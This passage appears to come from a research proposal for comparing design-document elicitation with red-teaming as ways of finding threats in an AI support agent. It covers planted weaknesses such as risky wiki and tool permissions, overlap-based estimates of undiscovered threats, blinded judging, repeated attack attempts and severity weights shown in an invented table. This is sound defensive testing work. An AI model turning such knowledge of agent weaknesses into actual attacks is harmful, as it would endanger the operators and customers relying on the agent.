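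The researchers would build some weaknesses into the agent, such as a dangerous combination of wiki rights and tool permissions. Because they know the full list, they can calculate recall, the share of these weaknesses that each method finds. The weaknesses must be recognisable in both the documents and the running agent, or the test will favour one method. The researchers could also add coding errors that no design document would reveal, and report those results separately.

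The teams will also find threats that the researchers didn't plant, which show whether a method can go beyond what the researchers imagined. The total number of unseeded threats is unknown, but the researchers can check the overlap method on the seeds first. Suppose there are 12 seeds, and two teams find 8 and 6 of them, with 5 in common. Chapman's estimate would be 9.5, which is 2.5 too low. A similar error is likely for the unseeded threats if they are about as hard to find as the seeds.

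To keep the judges from knowing which method produced each finding, an editor would rewrite all the findings in the common form and remove clues such as transcripts of successful attacks. The judges would then decide whether each threat is plausible and which findings describe the same threat. Independent testers would then try each plausible threat on the agent the same number of times. If every attempt fails, the threat would stay on the list as undemonstrated, since the attack might work with different wording or on a later model.

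STAR has a useful procedure for handling disagreements. Two people rate each case on a four-point scale and explain their reasons, and a third reviews the case if their ratings differ by two points or more. The choice of judges also matters. Annotators from the group under attack judged that a hate speech rule had been broken in 50 per cent of conversations, compared with about 40 per cent for other annotators. The judges for a support agent should therefore include someone who deals with customers, not only security specialists.

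**Severity weights.** The researchers would have to fix the weights before they see any results, because the weights can decide the winner. The following numbers are invented:

| | Elicitation | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Minor threats | 12 | 5 |
| Moderate threats | 6 | 5 |
| Severe threats | 2 | 5 |
| **Unweighted total** | **20** | **15** |
| Total with weights of 1, 2 and 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Total with weights of 1, 3 and 9 | 48 | 65 |

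Elicitation scores higher on the simple count, the two methods tie under the first set of weights, and red-teaming scores higher under the second. A published comparison should therefore give the numbers for each severity level so that readers can apply their own weights.

Finding a threat early is more useful if it takes less work to fix then. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021) hypothesizes that, in conventional software, the effort of fixing a vulnerability varies with the technique that found it. To test the effect of timing for agents, researchers could have one group of developers change the design before building the agent, and another repair a finished agent against the same threats. Both groups would record their hours, including time spent repeating tests. The first group's total should include time spent on defences against attacks that turn out not to work,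 and the researchers should note any useful feature the group gave up to defend against those attacks.
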